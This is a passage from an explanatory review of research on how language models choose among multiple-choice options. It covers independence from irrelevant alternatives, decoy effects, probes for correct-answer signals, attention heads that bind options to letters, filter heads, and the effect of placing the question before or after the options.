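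The ratios were far less stable. The researchers added a portfolio with a worse return and worse risk than both A and B, and measured how much the ratio of A's probability to B's changed. On their index, 1 means no change. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, a change by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12, a factor of about 15. A large change in the ratio can have little effect on which option the model chooses. If A's probability drops from 99% to 94% and B gets the rest, the ratio changes by a factor of about six, but the model still almost always chooses A. According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of preference stayed fairly stable, but the strength of preference did not.

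Across all 12 models, the correlation between position bias and the size of the changes in the ratios is only about 0.24. Position bias is a suspected cause because some of the models with the largest changes also strongly favoured one of two identical portfolios. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an extreme position bias and fairly stable ratios, while Gemma 2 9B had little position bias and unstable ratios.

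Another possibility is that a third option makes the decision rule more or less decisive. If every difference between softmax scores doubles, a ratio of 2:1 becomes 4:1, although the options keep their relative values. This could also explain an example in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), where removing the low-probability answer "not at all important" from a survey question on the importance of family might change the split between "very important" and "not very important" from 84% and 7% to 75% and 15%. The ratio would fall from 12:1 to 5:1, but the order would stay the same.

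An evaluator can separate comparison from a change in decisiveness by varying which option is added. Decisiveness should change in much the same way whatever the extra option is, while the effect of comparison should depend on that option's content. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* did this with Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for each option. The researchers started with the right answer and its strongest rival, then added an unrelated option, a random one, one similar to the right answer, one similar to the rival, or a paraphrase of the rival. They balanced the order of the first two options and ran every set twice to measure noise.

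On items where both original options had a real chance of being chosen, every kind of added option changed the ratio by more than noise could explain. Noise alone typically changed the ratio by a factor of about 1.2. After subtracting it, the typical change was a factor of 1.2 for an unrelated option and 1.5 to 1.7 for the paraphrase. An option similar to the rival took probability mainly from the rival, while one similar to the right answer had no clear effect in either direction. A general change in decisiveness would not produce this difference.

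The paraphrase gave the clearest result. Before the researchers added it, the right answer had an average probability of 66%. Under the Luce rule, adding an exact copy of the rival as a third option would lower this to 49%. The paraphrase lowered it only to 64%, so it took nearly all its probability from the option it repeated. Jev's probabilities must therefore have depended on how the two options were related.

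The study also ran the same test on two other models. For Kev-4B, which scores options independently, the ratios typically changed by only 1 to 3%. This confirms that the test does not detect comparison where there is none. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which read all the options in one prompt, a single added option typically changed the ratio by a factor of two to three. These changes are harder to interpret than Jev's because the paraphrase raised the ratio about as often as it lowered it, so they may reflect a general sensitivity to the prompt.

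The effect on Jev's final answers was small. On banking questions, adding an option other than the paraphrase changed the top choice in 5 to 6% of cases, compared with 1% when the same call was repeated.

### Decoys

A decoy is an added option that is clearly worse than one of the two original options but not the other. Adding a decoy often makes people more likely to choose the option it is clearly worse than, which researchers call the attraction effect. This violates regularity, so random variation in fixed values cannot explain it.

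In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) looked for the effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, the model had to hire a nurse. Candidate A had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and candidate B had 6 and 3. The prompt described both qualifications as equally important. The decoy, candidate C, had 2 and 5, worse than A on both counts but better than B in patient care.

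Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the candidate in A's position in all six occupations tested, and it did the same for GPT-4 in five. A warning about the effect did not remove it. Both models are old and replied with only a letter, so newer models that reason in writing may behave differently.

The controls rule out most other explanations. The researchers used all six orders of the candidates and collected 600 answers from GPT-4 in each condition, which kept the standard error at about 2 percentage points. Averaging over orders does not fully remove position bias, because adding a third candidate also adds a third position. But when the researchers made the decoy worse than B instead of A, it helped B. Position bias and wording were the same in both versions, so they cannot explain why the effect changed direction. Candidates worse than both A and B had little influence.

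*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that this pattern, the attraction effect, can arise when someone ranks the options on each attribute and then combines the ranks. Without the decoy, A is second in clinical decision-making and first in patient care, and B is the reverse, so each has a rank total of 3. The decoy comes third in clinical decision-making and second in patient care, which pushes B down to third in patient care. B's total rises to 4 and A's stays at 3, so A wins even though neither candidate has changed. The hiring results don't show that GPT-4 uses this method, but they are hard to explain without some form of comparison.

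### Why consistency does not prove independent scoring

A model that compares options can pass all these tests. If it decides which of two animals is heavier by comparing their masses, its choices will be transitive because the masses have an order. A model that is certain of the right answer will also keep choosing it whatever the other options are.

A model can behave as if its values for the options were fixed even when they change with every added option. Suppose it subtracts the list's average from each option's score. With two options worth 5 and 3 points, the average is 4, and the adjusted values are 1 and −1. Adding an option worth 1 point lowers the average to 3, and the first two options' adjusted values become 2 and 0. The difference between them is still 2, so their order and Luce ratio stay the same. No test of the model's choices or probabilities could distinguish it from a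 model that scores each option alone, but examining its internal states might.

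## Does the model mark each option right or wrong as it reads?

A model's choices can't always show how it made them, so researchers have also looked inside models. A model might judge each option as soon as it has read it. In the renewable-energy item, the internal state at the end of "solar" would then contain a mark for "right", and the states at the end of "coal", "oil" and "natural gas" would contain a mark for "wrong". The model would only have to find the option marked right and output its letter. A correct-answer signal is a mark of this kind, in the form of a direction in the internal states at the end of an option.

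The evidence again comes from models of up to about 70 billion parameters, mostly answering without written reasoning.

### Heads that find the right option

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the parts of Chinchilla that produce the answer letter. Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They used six MMLU subjects in which it did well, so that gaps in its knowledge would not affect the results. Only 32 heads and 13 feed-forward networks accounted for 80% of what the model's parts added directly to the correct letter's score.

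Some of these are correct-letter heads. At the last position of the prompt, they put most of their weight on the letter of the correct option, such as the C before "solar", and raise that letter's score. But the state at C cannot encode whether "solar" is correct, because the letter comes before the text. Lieberum and colleagues traced part of this information to other heads, which they call content gatherers. These heads put their weight on the last words of the correct option and carry information from there to the last position, where the correct-letter heads can use it.

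Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, found heads in many open models that select an option by the line break after it, the first position at which the model has read the whole option. They gave each option *i* a score from a single head,

$$S_i = q \cdot k_i$$

where $k_i$ is a list of numbers that the head computes from the state at the line break after option *i*, and $q$ is a list that it computes from the state at the last position. A head normally uses products like these, adjusted for the distance between the positions, to set its weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the option with the highest score from one well-chosen head gave 64% accuracy on HellaSwag, while the model's own letters were right only 39% of the time. On MMLU the gain was much smaller, from 59% to 62.5%. Switching off all the heads of this type brought the model's accuracy down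 almost to chance.

These heads could work in two ways. The state after "solar" may contain a mark for "right" that the head attends to whatever the question is. Or the state may only describe solar power, in which case $q$ has to contain what the question asks for, and the judgement happens at the last position. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the content gatherers match options to the question in this second way, but they call this speculation. The heads' weights look the same in both cases. A linear probe can help distinguish them because it applies the same weights to every question, so it can only find a mark that means the same thing in all of them.

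Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied how the answer letter emerges at the last position. They ran Olmo 7B Instruct on two versions of an item with different correct letters and copied the state at the last position from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Copying the state at layer 24 of 32 changed the answer, and a single attention head in that layer was responsible. Later layers mostly raised the chosen letter's probability. This method would miss a choice the model made before reaching the last position.

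### A probe at the end of each option

Wong and colleagues looked at earlier positions. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 questions from the easier part of ARC and on 100 colour-copying items. A typical colour item is "This object is white. What color is this object?", with the options white, grey, black and brown. Wiegreffe and colleagues had used real objects such as corn, whose colour a model might get from its training data instead of the prompt.

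The researchers saved the model's state at the line break after each option and trained a probe on 90% of the ARC questions to separate right options from wrong ones. They tested it on the rest using two measures. The first, AUC, is the probability that the probe scores a random right option above a random wrong one. Accuracy would have been misleading, since a probe that labeled every option as wrong would be correct 75% of the time. The second is how often the right option gets the highest probe score of the four, which happens 25% of the time by chance. Both measures were low in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high through the last layer.

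In the colour task, only the right option's text also appears in the question, so a probe trained on that task might only detect repeated words. Wong and colleagues therefore applied the ARC probe to the colour items without retraining it. Both measures reached 100% from layer 12 onwards in Llama and layer 20 onwards in Qwen.

The direction is therefore not specific to science questions. But it may represent something broader than correctness, such as how well an option fits the question. A wrong option that repeats words from the question could still fit well, so testing the probe on such options would help distinguish fit from correctness.

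It is also unclear whether the signal marks the correct option or the option the model will choose. The paper describes the probe's target both ways, and the two differ only on items the model gets wrong. If the probe picks out the correct option on those items, the model has information that it fails to use. If it picks out the model's wrong choice, the signal records the model's preference.

### From the winning option to its letter

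A model that has marked the right option still has to match it to its letter, and smaller models can fail at this step. In tests by Lieberum and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 26% on MMLU when it had to give a letter and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter version got 68% with letters and 65% with text. When the models only had to find the option that repeated a given word, only the largest did better than chance.

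Symbol binding can also appear suddenly in training. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved versions of Olmo 7B on their colour task and found that its accuracy rose from near chance to almost 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000.

To find out when the model selects an option and when it selects a letter, Wong and colleagues trained another probe on ARC to predict the winner among A, B, C and D. They applied it at the line break after the last option and at each part of the text that follows ("Answer", a colon and an opening bracket). At the line break, the probe could already predict the winner from the middle layers. In the text that follows, it could do so only from the later layers, where its accuracy rose sharply.

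In an ordinary item, the third option always has the letter C, so a probe that outputs C may be reading either the place or the letter. The researchers separated the two by reassigning the letters while keeping the options in order. In the energy item, the list might become:

- D: coal
- A: oil
- B: solar
- C: natural gas

Solar is still third, but its letter is now B. A probe will therefore output C if it reads position and B if it reads the letter. After the last option, the middle layers contained the right option's position, and the probe did not output the new letter in any layer. Near the end of the prompt, the late layers contained the letter, and the probe no longer output the position.

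Wong and colleagues conclude that the models select an option right after reading the last one, then bind it to a letter shortly before the answer. The researchers say the early choice is about content, but this test can't distinguish choosing "solar" from choosing "the third option", because solar is third in both versions.

Other experiments also suggest that models find the answer's position before its letter. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labeled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right label only at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's position and layer 29 encodes its label. In Chinchilla, the correct-letter heads seem to look partly for a position, for example "the third item in a list", and partly for the specific letter C. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A to D with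 random letters, the information these heads use in their search still had a third to half of its usual effect.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for methods that trace mechanisms, provides causal evidence. The researchers use pairs of prompts that differ in both the position of the right answer and the labels. For example, the right option might be third in a list labelled A to D in the first prompt, and second in a list labelled Q, Z, R, X in the second prompt. The researchers copy part of the model's internal state from the second prompt into the first. If that part represents position, the model should now answer B, the label of the second option in the first prompt, but if it represents the label, the model should answer Z.

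The researchers found both kinds of information. On ARC items, in the best layer, a Gemma 2 model's answers matched the place prediction in 88% of cases and the label prediction in 94%. For a Llama 3.1 model, the figures were 84% and 99%. The researchers had trained their method to find directions with these effects, which makes success more likely. But when they copied the whole state, without such training, the answers still matched the place prediction in 74% of cases for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

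### Moving the mark to another option

The place of the winner and its letter both come after the judgement of the options. To test whether models use the correct-answer signal itself, Wong and colleagues changed the signal at the line breaks and left the rest of the state alone. If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, *h* is the state in an altered prompt and $h^*$ the saved state from the original prompt, the new state is

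$$h' = h + (w \cdot h^* - w \cdot h)\,w$$

If the saved state scores 3 on the probe's direction and the current one scores −1, the patch adds 4 units along that direction. The researchers measured the effect as

$$F = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the score that the model gives to the original prompt's correct letter before softmax. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the letter's original score.

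Suppose the altered prompt swaps the texts of oil and solar, so that solar moves from C to B. A patch can match the options of the two prompts by letter or by text. If it matches them by letter, option C, which now reads "oil", gets the signal that C had in the original prompt, so the patch marks oil as right and solar as wrong. If it matches them by text, solar and oil each get their own old signal, so their marks stay the same. In other altered prompts, the researchers swapped the letters and left the texts in place. The table gives the average effects of both kinds of patch, and of copying the whole state instead of only the signal.

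| Change to the prompt | Options matched by | Llama, signal only | Llama, whole state | Qwen, signal only | Qwen, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts swapped | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Texts swapped | Text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Letters swapped | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Letters swapped | Text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

Wong and colleagues interpret the higher values for matching by letter as a sign that the signal is tied more to the letter than to the text. A simpler explanation is that the signal only marks options as "right" or "wrong", which would produce almost the same pattern. Matching by text puts the "right" mark on an option that already has it, so the effect should be close to zero, as it was in three of the four cases. The −0.28 for Llama is harder to explain. Matching by letter moves the "right" mark to a wrong option, and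 the models' scores shifted towards that option's letter.

Under this interpretation, the experiment is good evidence that the models use a correct-answer signal. In Llama, changing one direction at two line breaks had 75% to 87% of the effect of restoring the original prompt. In Qwen, it had less than half the effect of restoring the prompt, so Qwen probably relies more on other information. These figures are averages of one letter's score and don't measure how often the models changed their answer.

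The researchers also copied the whole state at the end of each option. When the letters had changed places and they matched the options by text, each copied state came from the same text in the same position, with only a different letter in front of it. Copying it restored the original letter's score completely in Llama and by about three-quarters in Qwen, so the state seems to carry the option's letter as well. The model apparently links each text to its letter as it reads, even if the chosen letter only emerges near the end of the prompt.

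One result doesn't fit. With swapped texts and options matched by letter, copying the whole state in Llama had an effect of only 0.18, while copying only the signal, which is part of that state, had an effect of 0.75. Wong and colleagues suggest that the copied state clashes with the text around it.

### A winner that the model may not use

In the two-stage account, the model selects a winner right after the last option. Wong and colleagues tested this by patching the directions that their winner probe reads. Patching after the last option, where the probe could read the winner well, had almost no effect on the answer, and neither did patching at the word "Answer". The effect grew at the colon and rose above 1 at the opening bracket, the last position before the answer.

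Half of this test could not have shown an early effect. If the researchers swap only the letters, solar is third in both prompts, so a record of "third" is the same in both and copying it changes nothing. The prompts with swapped texts are informative because the right option moves from third place to second. Restoring "third" should have led the model back to C, but the effect was negligible in these prompts too.

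The early record of the winner may be a by-product. Any position after the options can collect their marks, and the line break after the last option is the first that can collect all four. The model could ignore that record and search the marks again from the end of the prompt. This would fit the strong effect of moving the marks and the presence of heads that read the ends of the options directly from the last position. The model would then mark all four options as it reads but select a winner only at the answer prompt.

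The model may still choose an answer early, in either of two ways. It may store the winner along directions that the probe misses. Researchers could check this by copying the whole state after the last option. Or it may use the patched record together with the marks on the separate options. The patch mostly left those marks unchanged, and they still indicated the other answer. Patching the record and the marks together, and then each alone, would show how much the record adds.

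In either case, the model may still identify an option's place in the list before its letter, since the evidence from Wiegreffe and colleagues comes only from the last position. It is still doubtful whether the model has chosen an option by the time it finishes reading the list.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, found a similar gap between prediction and use in two small Gemma 3 models. They split the models' internal states into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model would answer incorrectly, with an average AUC of about 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. They then changed selected features, one at a time, in the question or the options. Out of 41,280 changes, 35 corrected a wrong answer and 36 made a right answer wrong. Changing the selected features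 corrected only 0.19% of initially wrong cases, compared with 0.06% for random features.

This is only weak evidence against a correct-answer signal. A feature that predicts errors may represent uncertainty about the whole item instead of marking one option, and a single feature may be too small a part of the model's state to change its answer.

### Does the mark depend on earlier options?

A model that marks each option as it reads isn't necessarily scoring the options independently. For example, it may give solar a higher mark because two fossil fuels came before it.

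Models seem to carry information from one option to the next. Wong and colleagues looked for the directions along which the states at the option letters varied most. In the colour task, the states at a letter such as C formed separate groups depending on whether the option before it was right.

A model could use such information without comparing the options. Lieberum and colleagues describe a head that gives a letter no weight if the right option has already appeared, and otherwise gives it more weight the more wrong options have come before it. They think one of Chinchilla's heads may work roughly like this. In the energy item, A has no wrong options before it, B has one and C has two, while D comes after the right option and gets no weight, so the head picks C. It needs a separate judgement of each option and a running count, and solar's own value never changes.

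Most or all of the items in these experiments are separable, so a probe could be perfectly accurate on them whether or not the marks depend on other options. *PLOT* (2026), which studies Gemma-2-2B on a colour task of this type, describes the first step as finding the only option whose colour matches the one in the question. A model can check each option for a match without looking at the rest.

A more direct test would keep the question the same and solar in third place, but change the two options before it. Replacing coal and oil with peat and diesel, which are also wrong, would show how much solar's mark varies with wording alone. Replacing them with wind and tidal power would make both earlier options right. If solar's mark falls clearly further with wind and tidal power than with peat and diesel, it depends on whether the other options are right. Researchers could also leave the text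 unchanged, switch the model's mark for oil from wrong to right, and measure whether solar's mark falls.

The blog post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that a model can't judge some options at the point where it reads them. So even a mark that stayed the same in both tests could not be the whole mechanism.

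## What happens when an option cannot be judged as it is read?

A model can mark solar as right at the end of that option only if it has already read everything it needs to judge it. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* gives two cases where it has not. In the first, the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, so whether the first hand is right depends on the second. In the other, an important detail, sometimes the question itself, comes after the options.

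The rock-paper-scissors case is weak evidence because a model can still mark the second throw as it reads it, having seen both throws by then. If it marks the second throw "wrong", the first must be the winner. A correct-answer signal on the last option would be enough, although the model would have to compare the two throws to produce it. This argument comes from the post, which doesn't test any model on such items. Putting the question last is a stricter test, because the model then can't mark any option as it reads it.

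### The same heads in both orders

The experiment in the post used Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt had two versions, one with the question before the four options and one with the question after them. The four sets of questions were ARC-Easy, sums of two one-digit numbers, matching a definition to a word, and finding the option that repeats a given word.

The author measured how much each attention head added directly to the correct letter's score, much as Lieberum and colleagues had done with Chinchilla, and listed the heads that together supplied 80% of the total. The analysis covered only three combinations of model and question set, each with at least 90% accuracy in both orders: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on ARC-Easy, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on definitions, and Llama 3.2 3B on repeated words. In each case, the two orders produced nearly the same list of heads, and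 the top heads were identical and ranked the same.

The post concludes that models cannot rely mainly on marks at the options, because the same heads select the answer even when the question comes last and there are no such marks. This conflicts with a common account of these heads. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe heads that pull the correct answer forward by responding to a "correct answer" feature at the option.

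### How much accuracy do models lose?

If models relied heavily on marks, they should do worse when the question comes last. The post makes the same prediction, but describes the loss as slight for most models. The table gives the post's accuracy figures. Both figures in each pair come from the same set of questions.

| Model | Accuracy with the question first → with the options first |
|---|---|
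| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.2% → 27.4%; 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.4% → 25.0%; 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 44.8% → 25.0%; 100% → 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% → 55.2% (ARC-Easy); 30.0% → 25.0%; 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 41.8% → 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.0% → 85.6% (ARC-Easy); 70.0% → 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 98.6% → 91.8% (ARC-Easy); 80.8% → 44.4% |

Many of these losses are large. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36 points on ARC-Easy, which cut its lead over the 25% expected from guessing from 67 points to 30. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct lost only 7 points on ARC-Easy but 36 on another set. The small losses come mostly from questions that were very easy for the model, or so hard that it was close to guessing in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is an exception, since it gained 33 points with the options first.

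The 90% requirement also excluded the cases where the order mattered most. A model that does equally well when the question comes last can evidently manage without marks, and it may also depend on them less in the usual order. Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy would have been more informative, because reading the question first clearly helped it.

Even for the three combinations in the analysis, a list of heads shows which parts of the model contribute to the answer but not what information they use. The post acknowledges that a mechanism based on marks could run through the same heads.

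### Heads that match options to a question

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) investigated what such heads read. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a close relative of the largest model in the post, and had it answer immediately. In a typical prompt, the model is given a list containing a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, and has to name the fruit.

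A head's weight on an option depends on $q \cdot k_i$, where $q$ comes from the last position and $k_i$ from the option. The researchers took $q$ from a prompt that asked for a fruit and copied it into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. In certain heads, called "filter heads", the weight moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list. When they did this in 79 filter heads at once, less than 2% of the model's heads, the model chose the fruit in 86% of cases.

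The copied $q$ might have contained the answer to the first prompt, such as "plum", which resembles other fruits. To rule this out, the researchers took $q$ from prompts that asked for a fruit but listed none, and copying it still worked in 80% of cases. Adding the $q$ for "fruit" to the $q$ for "vehicle" made the model select either type, with 65% success. When they copied $q$ and also swapped the $k$ of the fruit with that of an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. So $q$ seems to represent what to look for, and $k_i$ what each option is.

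The same heads also found people by profession (84%), but they did worse with nationality (50%) and almost never found a rhyme (4%), so they seem to handle meaning rather than sound.

A filter head judges the options late, but it doesn't have to compare them. Leaving out a scaling constant, its weight on option *i* is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

This is the Luce rule again, so adding an option doesn't change the ratios between the other weights if $q$ and the $k_i$ stay the same. The experiments suggest that both can. A $q$ from one list works on another, so the part of $q$ that matters doesn't depend on which options are present. The researchers also replaced the states at every option with states from a neutral text that mentioned the same object but asked no question. Such a text need not mention the other options. When the question came last, the model still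 answered 96% of the items correctly.

In these tasks, the model appears to score each option independently at the end of the prompt and then favour the one with the highest score. But each option could be judged without the others, so the result doesn't show what the model would do with a question that requires comparing them.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also give examples where the same heads attend mainly to the odd one out in a list, but they did not test this systematically. If the pattern holds, $q$ would have to depend on the options. It would have to match a vehicle when the list is car, dog and cat, and an animal when the list is car, dog and truck. The model would first have to work out what most of the options have in common, which would mean comparing them. Copying $q$ from an odd-one-out prompt into a new list would test this.

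### Marks when the question comes first

When the question came before the list, copying $q$ had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was now judging each option as it read it and storing a mark they call a flag. They compared the two methods to eager evaluation in programming, where a program computes a result in advance, and lazy evaluation, where it waits until it needs the result.

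They first removed the marks by swapping in states from neutral texts. This had hardly mattered when the question came last, but when it came first, accuracy fell to 46%. That is still well above chance for lists of about five objects, so the model must have had another way to find some of the answers.

Next, the researchers changed the model's internal states to mark a wrong option as correct. Suppose the list contains a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, and the prompt asks for the vehicle. They would replace the states at "phone" with states from a run that asked for an electronic device, where the phone was the right answer. At every other option, they would use states from runs in which that option was wrong. They would also replace the states at the last two positions, one layer at a time, with states from a run that asked for the fruit.

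Overwriting the states at an early or early-to-middle layer consistently made the model choose the phone. A leftover trace of "electronic device" can't explain this, because neither the prompt nor the overwritten states contained a request for one. The phone's state must have contained something more general, such as "this one matches". When the question came last, the planted states had almost no influence.

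This extends the evidence for marks to a model with 70 billion parameters, where Wong and colleagues studied models with 3 and 8 billion. The experiment replaced everything the model had stored at each option, so it doesn't show that the mark is a single direction. It also doesn't show whether the mark depends on earlier options, because the list was the same in all the runs.

### Can both studies be right?

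The post found the same heads whether the question came first or last, while Sen Sharma and colleagues found different methods for the two orders. Both findings can be true if the same head can read different information in each order. With the question last, $q$ might contain "renewable" and the $k$ for solar might describe solar power. With the question first, $q$ might contain "the option with the mark" and the $k$ for solar might contain the mark. The product of $q$ and $k$ would be high for solar in both orders, so a list of heads would look the same.

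Another possibility is that the shared heads act after the model has chosen an option. The post ranked heads by their direct contribution to the letter's score, which favours heads that act late in the computation. The filter heads in Llama 3.3 70B are mostly in layers 28 to 50 of 80. Copying the output of these heads between prompts raised the scores of both the chosen object and the object at the same position in the other list. The heads therefore seem to pass on both an object and a position. Later heads could turn that position into a letter in the same way, however the model arrived at it.

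A model can also use both methods at once. When the question came first, $q$ still contained some information about the question. When the researchers copied this $q$ into a prompt with the question last, it determined the choice in 40% of cases.

The post's result therefore shows that marks are not the only mechanism, but they could still be the main one in the usual order, with the question first. Removing the marks in the post's own setting would settle this. If accuracy on ARC-Easy then fell sharply with the question first but hardly at all with the question last, the same heads would be reading different information in the two orders or getting it from different sources.

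### Counting and checking

Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested how much the model's accuracy depends on filter heads. For each of six tasks, all with the question last, they located the heads and then stopped them from bringing information about the list to the last position. The table gives accuracy on items that the model had answered correctly before this change, so the baseline is always 100%.

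| Task | Heads blocked | Accuracy afterwards | After blocking as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the one matching object | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the letter of the matching object | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first matching object | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last matching object | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching objects | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether any object matches | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

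With these heads blocked, the model could hardly choose an object, but it could still count matches and check whether there were any. Its 0.4% accuracy on lettered lists is far below chance, so it may also have needed these heads to produce a sensible letter.

According to the researchers, counting shares some components with choosing but probably also relies on others that they didn't identify. Copying $q$ from one prompt to another had little effect on checking, even when both prompts were checking tasks, so the model probably checks in another way.

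Choosing and counting may differ because a head's attention weights always add up to one, which makes its output an average. If a list contains a train and a car, a head that attends to vehicles might give each a weight of one half. Its output would then be something like "vehicle", much as if the list had contained only one. That helps the model name a vehicle but carries little information about how many there are. Checking might also happen earlier in the prompt. When the model reaches "appliance" in "Do you see a kitchen appliance in the list above?", it has already processed the whole list and could look for a match at that point. The researchers blocked only what the heads brought to the last position, so an earlier check would not have been affected.

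Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test "all of the above" or "none of the above", so extending their results to these formats is an inference. A model can answer the first by counting and the second by checking for a match. If the results do extend, these formats would depend on different components from ordinary items. But Sen Sharma and colleagues asked the model explicitly for a count or a yes-or-no answer, whereas an item with "none of the above" still requires it to choose an option. A filter head could then put most of its weight on the closest match even when no option is right, which would look like choosing the least incorrect option.

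### When judging late is harder

In the category lists, accuracy was almost the same whether the question came before or after the list. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named the right object in 99.5% of cases with the question first and 98.4% with it last. On ARC-Easy, the base version of the same model lost 36 points when the question came last. One likely reason for the difference is that the model's state at "peach" already contains the fact that a peach is a fruit, so the model only has to match that fact to the question at the end. A science question may ask for something about an option that the model would not work out without knowing the question.

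Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, studied a task in which judging the options after reading them is even harder. They gave reading comprehension questions to 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, placing the passage before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. Removing the passage gave nearly the same accuracy as putting it last, so most models made little use of it when it came last.

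The order seems to matter because the options cannot draw on a passage that comes later. In models where every position can draw on every other, the two orders differed by practically nothing, just 0.02 points. Five worked examples raised accuracy with the passage last by only about 3 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to be the main cause. The models hadn't lost the options either, since they could repeat them at least as well with the passage last as with the passage first.

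Ok and Lee then copied the option states from the passage-first prompt into the passage-last prompt, which raised accuracy from 54.5% to 60.5% and closed about 40% of the gap between the two orders. When they instead repeated the options after the passage, accuracy rose to 62.8%. These gains suggest that models answer better when the option states already reflect the evidence.

In another test, the researchers put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% with the passage last. The options can't attend to the passage in the passage-last prompt either, so this restriction alone can't explain the whole drop. Blocking attention may have disrupted the models in other ways.

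None of the four options can draw on a passage that comes after them, so this limit also doesn't explain why the loss was 22 points when the right answer was A and only 10 when it was D. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage, but a tendency to choose the last option when unsure could produce the same pattern.

Written reasoning reduced the difference between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points on average, and by 83% in a larger Gemini model. The results for models that answer immediately may therefore be weak evidence about models that reason first.

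The effect also appears in commercial models. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each prompt twice in a row and told them not to reason. Across all tests, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. With step-by-step reasoning, repetition made little difference.

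On multiple-choice tests, repeating the prompt helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it. In the second copy of the prompt, the model can read each option in light of the question and all the other options, including later ones. If the question came first, it was already available when the model read the options in the first copy, so the second copy mainly adds access to later options. If the options came first, the second copy adds access to the question as well. The larger gain in that order suggests that reading options without the question hurts more than reading them without the later options. This is only indirect evidence, and it comes from ordinary tests such as ARC, where most items don't require comparison.

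### Do the options interact in later layers?

If a model compares options at all, the later layers are a natural place to look. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, looked for signs of comparison by measuring how strongly the states at different positions vary together. For two positions *i* and *j* in the same layer, the measure is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{D}\, \tilde h_i \cdot \tilde h_j$$

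where $\tilde h_i$ is the state at position *i* minus the average state over the whole prompt, and *D* is how many numbers a state contains. The values for all pairs of positions form a token covariance map. To measure the relation between two options, Eliasof averages the size of $C_{ij}$, ignoring its sign, over all pairs of positions with one in each option.

Suppose each state has only two numbers and, after subtracting the average, coal is (2, 1), oil is (1, 2) and solar is (−2, −1). The value for coal and oil is (2 + 2)/2 = 2. For coal and solar it is (−4 − 1)/2 = −2.5, which counts as 2.5. Options therefore score high if their states are very similar or point in opposite directions.

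Across 14 open models and 12 tests, the maps showed the same pattern. The states varied in many ways in early layers, then became much more alike. In later layers the differences returned, along with strong relations between the options and between the options and the question. The relations between options were strongest in tests of knowledge and tests that ask for the best continuation of a text. In the three models where Eliasof checked the timing, the right answer was easiest to read out well after the states were most alike. In Qwen2.5-7B, the states were most alike about 11% of the way through the layers, and the answer was easiest to read out at about 74%.

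Eliasof calls this course "compress-then-compare", but covariance doesn't prove that the model compares the options. Coal and oil are both fossil fuels, so their states would probably be similar even if the model had read them in separate prompts. Replacing a wrong option with an irrelevant one weakened the relations between options relative to those within each option. This could be because the model compared the options less, or because the new option had less in common with the others.

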